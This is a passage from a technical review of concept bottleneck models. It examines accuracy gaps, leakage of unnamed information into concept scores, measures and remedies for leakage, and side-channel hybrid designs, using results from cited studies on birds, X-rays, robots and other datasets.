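However, the class name stayed in every sentence, so CLIP never had to recognise a waffle from its description alone. The experiment shows that the descriptions added little to a name that already worked. The real descriptions still had some value. Accuracy fell to 55.03% when each class received another class's descriptions, and it rose from 59.47% to 60.21% when Roth and colleagues combined real descriptions with random ones and a broad category such as "food".

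Tapli and colleagues ran the test on actual bottlenecks, where no class name can help. With random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" for concepts, or with terms from Roman law, a model of the label-free type still scored more than 85% on ImageNet100. They explain this with a line of algebra. If f(x) is the activation, the first linear layer multiplies it by a table of weights W₁ to get concept scores, and the second multiplies those by W₂ to get class scores:

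W₂(W₁ f(x)) = (W₂W₁) f(x) = W f(x)

Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, and one linear layer on the activations is a linear probe. So the concepts between the two layers need not restrict the model.

In the estate agent's case, the labels on the form make no difference as long as there are enough boxes. Suppose a house has 3 bedrooms and 1 bathroom. A box labelled "jurisprudence" holds their sum, 4, and another labelled "foot loud" holds their difference, 2. A colleague who has seen enough forms and prices can work out the original numbers, since half of 4 + 2 is 3 bedrooms and half of 4 − 2 is 1 bathroom.

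Srivastava and colleagues proved how many are enough. Let the activation contain d numbers, and let each of k "concepts" be a random weighted sum of them, with no training at all. Take any score that a linear classifier could compute from the activation, and let E be the average squared error of the best attempt to recover that score from the k concepts. Then

E ≤ λ‖w‖² (1 − k/d) when k is smaller than d, and E = 0 otherwise

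where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction and ‖w‖² measures the size of the classifier's weights. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as numbers in the activation. A small gap then says nothing about the words.

One way to make accuracy depend on the choice of words is to stop the model's layers from collapsing into one. Tapli and colleagues did this by adding a simple non-linear step to the part of the model that computes the concept scores. On ImageNet100, irrelevant words then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, though the model still classified roughly 60% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would get 1%. The accuracy gap for relevant concepts also widened, to 5.8 points on ImageNet100 and 11.9 on Places365 with their best training method. Schrodi and colleagues had found a gap of only 3 points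 on Places365 for the purely linear label-free method. The two studies used different image networks and scoring models, so the Places365 figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that linear bottlenecks have small gaps partly because their layers collapse.

The other way is to limit how many concepts the final layer may use. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts as the average number of non-zero weights per class. They recommend comparing models at a limit of five, which is few enough for a person to check. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

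| Accuracy with five concepts per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
| Label-free | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

At this limit random concepts do much worse, and the methods differ widely. But the limit does not always stop random concepts from scoring well. The table's figures come from a CLIP image network. With a network already trained to classify birds, random concepts reached 68.9% on CUB, compared with 53.5% for the label-free method. This is probably because such a network already separates the pictures by species, so even a random mixture of its numbers contains a lot of information about the answer. VLG-CBM still did better than random concepts, at 75.8%. Its concept scores therefore contain more information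 than a random mixture does, but this alone does not show that the extra information is what the names describe.

Showing users only the five most important concepts doesn't replace limiting how many concepts a model can use, because the concepts left out can also affect its answers. Srivastava and colleagues took bottleneck models trained without such a limit and deleted the weights for all but the top five concepts. This changed 49% of the label-free model's answers on CUB and 81% of LaBo's.

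### Splitting the gap into parts

A gap is the sum of several differences, and only one of them concerns the vocabulary. Let U be the accuracy of the unrestricted model and B that of the bottleneck. Let T be the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from the true concept values, and S the accuracy of the bottleneck's simple kind of final layer when it learns from the true values. Then

U − B = (U − T) + (T − S) + (S − B)

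The first difference is the accuracy lost because some useful features have no name. The second is the accuracy lost because the final layer is simple. For example, if a diagnosis applies when a patient has exactly one of two signs, no weighted sum of the two signs can express that rule, even though both signs have names. The third is the accuracy lost through errors in recognising concepts.

Suppose the four accuracies are as follows.

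| Model | Accuracy | Points lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model (U) | 85% | |
| Best classifier on true concepts (T) | 78% | 7 |
| Simple final layer on true concepts (S) | 76% | 2 |
| Actual bottleneck (B) | 80% | −4 |

The accuracy gap is 7 + 2 − 4 = 5 points, although missing vocabulary alone lowers accuracy by 7. The bottleneck is 4 points more accurate with its own concept guesses than the same kind of final layer is with the true concepts. Mistaken guesses would lower its accuracy, so the improvement must come from leakage. The 4 points are also a net figure, since mistakes might lower accuracy by 3 points while leakage raises it by 7.

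Real cases can be far more extreme. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared hard (yes-or-no) bottlenecks with soft ones. One of its datasets, PartImageNet, has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them coarse parts that many classes share.

| Model | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Soft bottlenecks | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
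| Hard bottlenecks | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |

On PartImageNet, a classifier given the true concept values reached only about 12% accuracy, so the missing vocabulary lowers accuracy by about 65 points. The hard bottlenecks lose nearly that much. The plain soft bottleneck reaches 71% and loses only 6 points, because its concept scores also carry information that the concepts themselves do not contain, which recovers about 59 points. Checking concept accuracy would not reveal this extra information, since the soft bottlenecks recognised 98–99% of the concepts correctly.

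On CUB, by contrast, even the hard bottlenecks have almost no accuracy gap. Saralajew and colleagues point out that with the smoothed labels, a list of yes-or-no values is enough to identify the species, so restricting the scores to yes or no does not keep the extra information out.

Hard bottlenecks can also make a vocabulary look worse than it is. Pascal-Part has four concepts for every class, yet the three hard models lose between 19 and 37 points. All three use the same vocabulary, so at least 18 points of the worst model's loss must have another cause. Alshami and colleagues report that such models are difficult to train.

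### When the gap is too large or too small

Checking how far the gap can be from the out-of-vocabulary signal requires a task where the right answer is known to depend on particular concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) builds one from pictures of cartoon robots. Each robot belongs to one of two types, and seven body-part concepts, such as the shape of its feet, determine how likely each type is. Given all seven concepts, the picture adds no information about the type, so the out-of-vocabulary signal is zero.

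An unrestricted network reached 88% accuracy on this task, and a bottleneck with all seven concepts reached 84.5%. The 3.5-point gap came from errors in recognizing the concepts, not from useful information missing from them. The bottleneck was worst at telling whether a robot had knees, where it did no better than chance. When the researchers corrected its concepts by hand, its accuracy rose to 92.0%, higher than the unrestricted network's.

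They then made the vocabulary incomplete in a realistic way, replacing the general concept for foot shape with the six specific foot types an annotator would have seen in the training pictures. In the test, 40% of the robots had other foot types, so every foot concept was false for them. The bottleneck's accuracy was 77.6%, or 85.7% with all concepts corrected. After correction, it correctly classified about 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others.

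| Vocabulary | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All seven concepts | 3.5 | −4.0 |
| Foot shape replaced by six types | 10.4 | 2.3 |

Correcting the concepts removes the recognition errors and leaves a gap of 2.3 points to the unrestricted network, but this gap underestimates the accuracy lost by omitting the foot concept. The corrected bottleneck scored 6.3 points higher with the complete vocabulary. The gap is smaller because the unrestricted network had not learned the task perfectly either. For the same reason, the gap will not reflect the loss of a useful feature that the unrestricted network also failed to find. It will also not reflect the loss of a feature that changes only how confident a model should be.

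Leakage also makes the accuracy gap look too small, and correcting concepts by hand can reveal the leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues found that, for a vocabulary written by a language model, correcting every concept lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. Replacing the model's scores with its own yes-or-no answers had a similar effect, though it corrected no errors. The final layer had evidently relied on details of the scores that a yes or no removes.

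The most direct estimate of the accuracy lost to missing vocabulary is U − T, which requires a classifier trained on true concept values. The classifier needs accurate labels for every picture, because a wrong label for wing colour lowers T just as a missing word would. On CUB, T appears to be about 37%, and nobody knows how much of the shortfall comes from annotators' mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB.

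## Can unnamed features hide inside the scores of named concepts?

The soft bottlenecks on PartImageNet recognised nearly every concept correctly, but much of their accuracy on the final task came from leakage. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal this leakage because every score above 0.5 counts as the same correct "yes", so the exact score can carry plenty of other information.

Training on the final answer tends to fill that room. A jointly trained bottleneck minimises

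answer error + λ · concept error

where λ sets how much weight the concepts get. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and the model gives both a score of 0.9 for "black wings". If training lowers the ravens' score to 0.8, the concept error rises slightly, but the second half of the model can now tell the two birds apart, and the answer error may fall by much more. The sum goes down, so training keeps the change. In the worst case, as Almudévar and colleagues point out, a single score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept.

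### Two experiments from 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, reused the knee X-rays but reduced the number of concepts from ten to one. A single concept gives fairly little information about the severity of arthritis, so a real bottleneck should have predicted the grade poorly. The table gives the error in the predicted grade, with the range over the ten possible choices of concept.

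| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint bottleneck did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so the remaining concept's score carried extra information that its name does not describe. That information could have come from the nine removed concepts, since radiologists use them to assign the grade. The independent and sequential bottlenecks did about as well as the classifier given the true values, so Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested training the two halves independently.

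A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that keeping the answer out of the first half's training is not enough. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". With no fours or fives left, the true value of both concepts was always "no", so anyone predicting from those values alone would be right 50% of the time.

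They trained a network to predict the two concepts, without labels showing which digits were odd, and then froze it. A second network learned to predict whether a digit was odd or even from the first network's two concept scores alone. It reached 69% accuracy.

All of that advantage over guessing is leakage, because the true values contain no information. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "yes" and "no", so it varies with the image's general appearance even when the answer is always "no". The score for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main dimension along which the images differ, and that dimension alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

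Another of their experiments comes closer to an unnamed feature hiding among named ones. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no properties, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of them held. Only two properties had names. When these two agree, they settle the answer, and when they differ, the third decides it. Knowing only the two named properties therefore allows at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with these two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the unnamed property with an AUC of about 0.75, although the named properties carry no information about it. The dataset was small and artificial, which makes it possible to identify what leaked.

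### How to measure it

The simplest measure is surplus accuracy, B − T, where B is again the bottleneck's accuracy and T is the best accuracy possible from the true concept values. A clear surplus means the scores contain information beyond the named concepts, but errors in recognizing those concepts can hide it.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage in bits instead. For a concept with true value c and predicted score ĉ, concept-to-task leakage is

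max(0, [I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y)] / H(Y))

The bracket is the information the score contains about the answer, minus the information the true value contains about it. Dividing by H(Y), the total uncertainty about the answer, puts the result between 0 and 1. In the A-and-B example, H(Y) is two bits. The true value of A supplies one bit, and the four different soft scores supply two because they identify the class. The leakage is therefore (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The hard version of A has a leakage of 0.

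For a whole model, one averages the measure over the concepts. The average can miss information that the scores contain only in combination. A poorly recognised concept also lowers I(ĉ;Y), which can hide leakage in the same score. Nor does the measure identify what leaked, which could be an unnamed feature, another concept on the list, or a finer grading of the same concept, such as how black the wings are.

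A companion measure covers leakage between named concepts. For two concepts i and j, it is

max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

or how much more the two scores reveal about each other than the true values do. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under the microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread). The two are related, but doctors assess them separately, and a grade score that also reflects the stage could mislead them. In their experiments this kind of leakage usually mattered less than leakage about the answer.

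Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures and retrain the model. A model that relies on the labels' meaning should then do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a hard bottleneck stayed at or near chance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A stochastic bottleneck, which models how concepts depend on one another, reached 5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. The label-free bottleneck was almost as accurate as with the true labels, which fits the earlier finding that it works nearly as well with nonsense words. A model that falls to chance in this test may still use the wrong evidence for a concept when trained on real labels.

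### Concept embedding models

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and others proposed concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector (a list of numbers) in place of a single score. For every image, the network computes one vector for "present", one for "absent" and a probability p that the concept is present. It then mixes the vectors,

p · (present vector) + (1 − p) · (absent vector)

and passes the mixture on to the final layer. These models became popular because they are accurate even with a short list of concepts, and users can still correct a concept by setting p to 0 or 1.

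The user sees the score p, but the final layer uses the vectors. Concept labels constrain only p, so the vectors can carry almost anything from the image that helps with the answer. Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in these models whatever training settings they chose. Putting more weight on the concepts during training typically increased the leakage between concepts, although it reduces leakage in ordinary bottlenecks.

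Saralajew and colleagues measured what this means for the bird photographs. They trained an ordinary joint bottleneck and a concept embedding model, and then trained simple linear classifiers to identify the species from different parts of each model. This gives three gaps:

- bypass gap = the model's own accuracy − accuracy from its concept scores
- encoding gap = accuracy from its concept scores − accuracy from its yes-or-no answers
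- embedding gap = accuracy from its concept vectors − accuracy from its concept scores

The next table gives the accuracies. "Species labels" are the smoothed labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, and "photo labels" are the original labels for each picture.

| Model and labels | Own accuracy | From scores | From yes or no | From vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
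| Embedding, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary, photo labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Embedding, photo labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With photo labels, the embedding model has a bypass gap of 15 points and an embedding gap of 16, so its vectors can account for accuracy that its visible scores cannot. With species labels, the embedding model's bypass gap is 7 points. But even the ordinary bottleneck has a gap of almost 4 points there, although its answer depends only on its scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this may come from comparing a final layer trained with the rest of the model to one they fitted afterwards. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass.

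The encoding gap can also be misleading. With species labels it is close to zero, but only because the yes-or-no answers are already enough to identify most birds. With photo labels, the ordinary model's yes-or-no answers identify 52% of the birds, while the annotators' own labels identify only about 37%. Rounding the scores evidently did not remove all the extra information, perhaps because the model's mistakes depend on the species. Some of the extra accuracy may instead come from correcting annotators' errors, since a model trained on thousands of noisy labels may sometimes be right where the annotator was wrong.

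To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each score could depend on. They trained the scores on concept labels alone, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores.

| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
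| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information apparently came from parts of the picture outside any single patch. Some of the drop is a real loss of concepts, since a tiny patch cannot show the shape of a wing. With joint training added, the 33-pixel model's species accuracy rose to 55.0% and its concept accuracy fell to 70.6%, the same trade-off described at the start of this section.

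Even the 33-pixel model often used the wrong part of the bird. When trained on species labels, its scores for concepts about the body peaked near the body only 18% of the time. It predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, because the head reveals the species and the species determines every label. When the model was trained on photo labels, the share for body concepts rose to 46%.

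The embedding model's concept scores hardly depended on the relevant part of the bird. Blurring the part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did. Blurring the relevant part still changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, even though the concept scores changed so little.

### A near-perfect result for the wrong reason

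The robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues shows how a leakage measure can be falsely reassuring. They computed both measures from Parisini and colleagues for four kinds of model, each trained on the vocabulary that lacked a general concept for foot shape.

| Model | Concept-to-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
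| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The probabilistic model represents each concept by a range of possible vectors, and the energy-based model scores how well concepts and answers fit together. In the table, the energy-based model's concept scores contain almost no extra information. This is because the model predicts the answer directly from the image until somebody corrects a concept, so the answer does not depend on those scores. The figures come from a single training run, but the explanation follows from how the model works.

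Accuracy would not necessarily have exposed this either. The energy-based model reached 74.0% on this vocabulary, below the ordinary bottleneck's 77.6%, so its accuracy did not look too high for its concepts. When a user corrects a concept, the model switches to predicting from its concepts. With a vocabulary that CLIP had labelled automatically, this switch showed up as a fall in accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2% once users could correct a single concept per robot. A leakage measure is informative only for a model that has to use the scores being measured to produce its answer.

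### When someone corrects a concept

Leakage can make a model's answers worse when someone corrects its concept scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft bottlenecks on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both got essentially every concept and every answer right. The researchers then replaced all the scores with the true concept values, which should have made no difference. The model with λ = 0.1 stayed at 100% accuracy, but the one with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33% because its final layer depended on the exact scores.

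Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar pattern on real pictures. They compared bottlenecks trained on human labels with label-free ones, using a skin-lesion dataset and 25 of the bird species. They selected concepts to correct and corrected all of them.

| Dataset and concept labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, from clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, label-free | 69.7% | 68.8% |
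| Birds, from annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds, label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |

Before any corrections, the label-free bird model was more than twice as accurate as the other model, but afterwards it was far behind. These figures come from one training run, and part of the drop in accuracy may have another cause. A correction sets a label-free score to an extreme value, and the final layer may rarely have received so many extreme scores at once during training.

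Concept embedding models avoid most of this damage. When a user sets p to 1, the final layer receives the "present" vector, which the network has computed from the same image, so any other information in that vector is kept. For the same reason, a successful correction doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage. With the CLIP-labelled vocabulary, the embedding model's accuracy on robots was 84.8% both before and after the corrections. The corrections did no harm because the concepts had little influence on the model's answers. The benchmark corrects a concept only where a different value would probably change the answer, and for this model that was the case for only about 5% of robots.

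### Ways to remove leakage

Parisini and colleagues found that increasing λ, the weight on the concepts, reduces leakage, but that leakage levels off above zero. They also found that at values of about 10 or more, the model may no longer learn the task properly. Making the scores uncorrelated with one another does not eliminate leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still share information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that decorrelates the scores and could still predict each concept from the parts of the model reserved for others.

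A hard bottleneck is more reliable, provided that its first half learns only from concept labels. The model then loses roughly the accuracy that the missing concepts would have added. When Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from three artificial datasets, a classifier given the true values of the remaining concepts fell from 100% accuracy to 79%, 75% and 66%. A leak-free model would lose about this much. The soft bottlenecks compensated through leakage, which increased in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and λ.

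A concept's yes-or-no values can still carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues created 100 meaningless concepts by drawing random dividing lines through a set of digit images. The yes-or-no values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and the soft scores with 92%. The 78% is not leakage, because the concepts' true values contain that information. But even when a concept's yes-or-no values are useful, its name may have nothing to do with the answer.

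Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores and penalise the extra information directly. They write Zⱼ for the score of concept j and add a penalty that pushes

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ)

towards zero. This is what the score still reveals about the image X to someone who already knows the true value Cⱼ. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty is in practice the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Their method also adds random noise to every score, with a typical size of 1. In the A-and-B example, the penalty would pull the scores 0.9 and 0.7 towards the same target, and the noise would drown out any tiny difference that remained. The fixed targets also give corrections a clear meaning, since "yes" is always +3.

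If the penalty worked perfectly, the scores would contain only the true concepts, and the model could be no more accurate than the best classifier given the true values. The penalty therefore cannot avoid a hard bottleneck's loss of accuracy when the vocabulary is incomplete, but developers can choose how much of that loss to accept by adjusting the penalty's weight. Alshami and colleagues mention a simpler step, training for higher concept accuracy. They found that this can also reduce leakage, and it avoids the difficulties of training hard models.

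### The argument for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, he says, so a useful concept-based model has to let the missing information reach its answer. Without that information the model would lose much of its accuracy, and hardly anyone would use it. He cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability.

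He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual Rᵢ that the correction leaves alone. If R stands for all the residuals together, the first condition is

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

so the residuals must supply the whole out-of-vocabulary signal. The other condition is that the information that concept i adds about the answer sits in C̄ᵢ, where a correction can reach it. The soft score in the A-and-B example fails, because correcting A overwrites B. The version with a separate unit for B meets both conditions.

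To train for this, he adds a term to the objective, namely the answer error after every concept has been set to its true value. The lowest error that the final layer can then reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

Training cannot change H(Y|C), which depends only on the task and the vocabulary, so it can reduce the error only by increasing I(Y;R|C). The extra term therefore rewards the model for putting task information that the concepts lack into the residuals, but it does not guarantee that each concept's information ends up in the right place. Espinosa Zarlenga suspects that it does anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and using a true concept that is already supplied is simpler than encoding it again.

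His main example is the bird model with 500 extra unnamed units, which was far more accurate than an almost leak-free bottleneck. It recognised the concepts about equally well, with an average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%, and became more accurate when users corrected them. He also compared the five inputs with the largest final-layer weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two leak-free models with different random starting values shared 4.5, while the model without the extra training term shared only 2.0 with the leak-free one.

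These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. They are less reassuring for people who use the concept labels for oversight, such as a doctor who checks the listed findings before accepting a diagnosis. The doctor needs the findings to be correct and corrections to have the right effect, and a model with benign leakage can meet both conditions. But the doctor also needs to know whether something not on the list decided the diagnosis, and neither condition limits what the residuals may contain. They could contain a subtle sign of disease, or a shortcut such as the presence of a chest drain, which is used to treat a collapsed lung. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

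Comparing the five largest weights does not settle the question either, because five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The unnamed units in Espinosa Zarlenga's example must matter a great deal, because they are the main difference between the two models, whose accuracy differs by 26 points.

He replies that with an incomplete vocabulary even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful. He does not mention that a hard bottleneck computes its answer only from the listed values, so a reader can work out exactly how it got from those values to the answer, even when the answer is wrong. With the leaky model, a reader can have the correct value for every concept and still not know why the model chose one species over another. The hard bottleneck's advantage is limited, though, because the audit on birds showed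 that a "yes" for wing colour may be based on the head.

The extra information is easier to oversee when it is in a separate unit, because developers can switch the unit off and see which answers change. If it is instead in the third decimal place of the score for "black wings", they cannot remove it without disturbing the concept, and a user who reads the score has no reason to suspect that it is there.

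## What happens when unnamed features get a channel of their own?

Developers who know that their vocabulary is incomplete can give the missing information its own path to the answer, so that it has less reason to leak into the concept scores. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, showed that one formula covers many such designs:

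p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)

Here x is the input, c the named concepts, z the content of the side channel and y the answer, and the sum runs over all values of c and z. One part of the model predicts c, another produces z, and the final layer computes y from both. The designs differ in the form of z, when the model learns it, and how they keep information about the named concepts out of it.

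### Fitting the residual last

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) build their hybrid around an already trained network in four steps.

1. For each concept, they take 50 pictures that show it and 50 that don't, and find the direction in the network's activations that best separates the two sets.
2. They measure how strongly a picture's activation points in each direction. These measurements are the concept scores.
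3. They train a linear layer, g, to predict the answer from the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
4. They freeze everything so far and train another linear layer, r, on the whole activation.

The last step chooses r to minimise

E[L(g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)), y)]

where f(x) is the activation, f_C(x) the concept scores and L the answer error. The table gives the accuracy before and after adding r.

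| Dataset and vocabulary | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 170 concepts | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 170 concepts | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 527 phrases matched by CLIP | 70.1% | 60.0% | 69.1% |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the residual recovers 16 of the 18 missing accuracy points, or 9 of 10 with the better vocabulary. As in the label-free bottleneck, the linear layers are equivalent to a single layer, which could reach the same accuracy without any concepts. The concepts only divide the prediction into a named part and an unnamed part.

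The order of training decides how credit is divided between named and unnamed features. Suppose a third bedroom adds £60,000 to the price of a house and a sea view adds £40,000, but the estate agent's form has a box only for bedrooms. Three-quarters of the three-bedroom houses have the view, compared with a quarter of the two-bedroom houses. A rule that uses only the form will value the third bedroom at £80,000, because that figure includes £20,000 of the view's value. A residual fitted afterwards to the rule's errors then adds £40,000 for the view and takes £20,000 off for the third bedroom, so it corrects a named feature as well as capturing an unnamed one.

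Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changed predictions that the concept part was unsure about, which were usually wrong. They also found signs that the residual contained information about named concepts. In one experiment, every table in the training pictures came with a dog, while the test pictures showed tables with cats. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the other weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% in the model without a residual, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% in the hybrid, probably because the residual still contained information about the dog. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, however, the two models gained almost the same amount, 9.9 and 9.4 points.

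A residual also does not fix a model that responds badly to corrections. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tests the hybrid on datasets where correcting the concepts of a post-hoc bottleneck helped little. The residual raised accuracy slightly, but each correction improved accuracy no more than it had without the residual.

### Training the side channel with everything else

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add unnamed yes-or-no units to a hard bottleneck, 20 or 100 of them depending on the dataset. They train the whole model to maximise

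E[log p(c|x) + log E_z p(y|c,z)]

where E_z is the average over the values that the side channel may take. The first term rewards correct concepts, and the second rewards correct answers from the true concepts and the side channel together. The final layer and the side channel learn at the same time, so the concepts get no first claim on the signal. Since the final layer already receives the true concepts during training, the side channel gains little by repeating them, but the objective doesn't forbid it.

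Havasi and colleagues removed groups of concepts from CUB and from a set of hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". With the side channel, the hard bottleneck was as accurate as a leaky, jointly trained one. With the side channel switched off, it did as well as a hard bottleneck trained without one. Correcting concepts still helped, but it helped less on CUB when only one or two groups of concepts were left.

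That is a good result, but joint training does not guarantee it. In the A-and-B example, the side channel could carry the class itself, and the final layer could ignore A. The model would show the right value for A every time and be 100% accurate, but A would not affect its answers.

### Keeping the unknown part at right angles

Models that generate images depend even more on unnamed information, because no list of concepts specifies everything in a picture. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, give each concept a vector, as in a concept embedding model, and add one more vector for everything unknown. All parts train together to minimise

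generation error + α · concept error + β · overlap

The overlap is the average of |cos(wᵢ, u)|, where wᵢ is the vector for concept i and u is the unknown vector. It is zero when u is at right angles to every concept vector.

The researchers tested the design by switching on a concept in generated faces that lacked it, then having a separate classifier check whether it appeared in the new image. With eight concepts, this worked 25.6% of the time, compared with about 9% for two standard ways of controlling the same type of generator. Without the overlap penalty the rate fell to 19.9%, and without the unknown vector to 16.5%. Removing the unknown vector also made the images much worse, raising their score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, to 44.1. The complete models in the paper score between 8 and 10.

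The penalty evidently helps, but two vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. Suppose the vector for A is (1, 0) when A is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent, while the unknown vector is (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the same two cases. The vectors are always at right angles, yet either one reveals whether A is present. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this design in its background on concept-based language models, which a later section covers.

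### Letting a correction reach the side channel

In most of these designs, a user who corrects a concept leaves the side channel as it was. If the side channel contains information related to the mistake, the two may then disagree. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by treating the concept scores and the residual values as draws from one joint normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. When a user replaces the expected concept scores μ_c with corrected scores z_c, the expected residual changes from μ_r to

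μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

where Σ_cc describes how the concept scores vary with one another and Σ_rc how the residual values vary with them. With a single concept and a single residual value, the product Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ is just a number. If it is 0.5, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the residual by 1.

The model learns all its parts together. Its objective combines the concept error, the answer error and a penalty that keeps the learned links between variables sparse. It also includes the term that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for benign leakage, which is the answer error after every concept is set to its true value. Marcou and colleagues removed most of the concepts and tested the model with 20 residual values on birds and on AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

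| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck, no residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic bottleneck | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The residual recovers about 20 points on both datasets, but apparently for different reasons. On animals, the residual model is far more accurate than a linear classifier given the true concepts, so it almost certainly uses information outside the vocabulary, although a more flexible classifier might get more out of the nine concepts. On birds, a classifier given the true concepts reaches 84.9%, more than any of the models, because every bird of a species has the same labels. The hard bottleneck must therefore lose accuracy mostly by misrecognising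 concepts, and much of what the residual adds may be information about features that have names.

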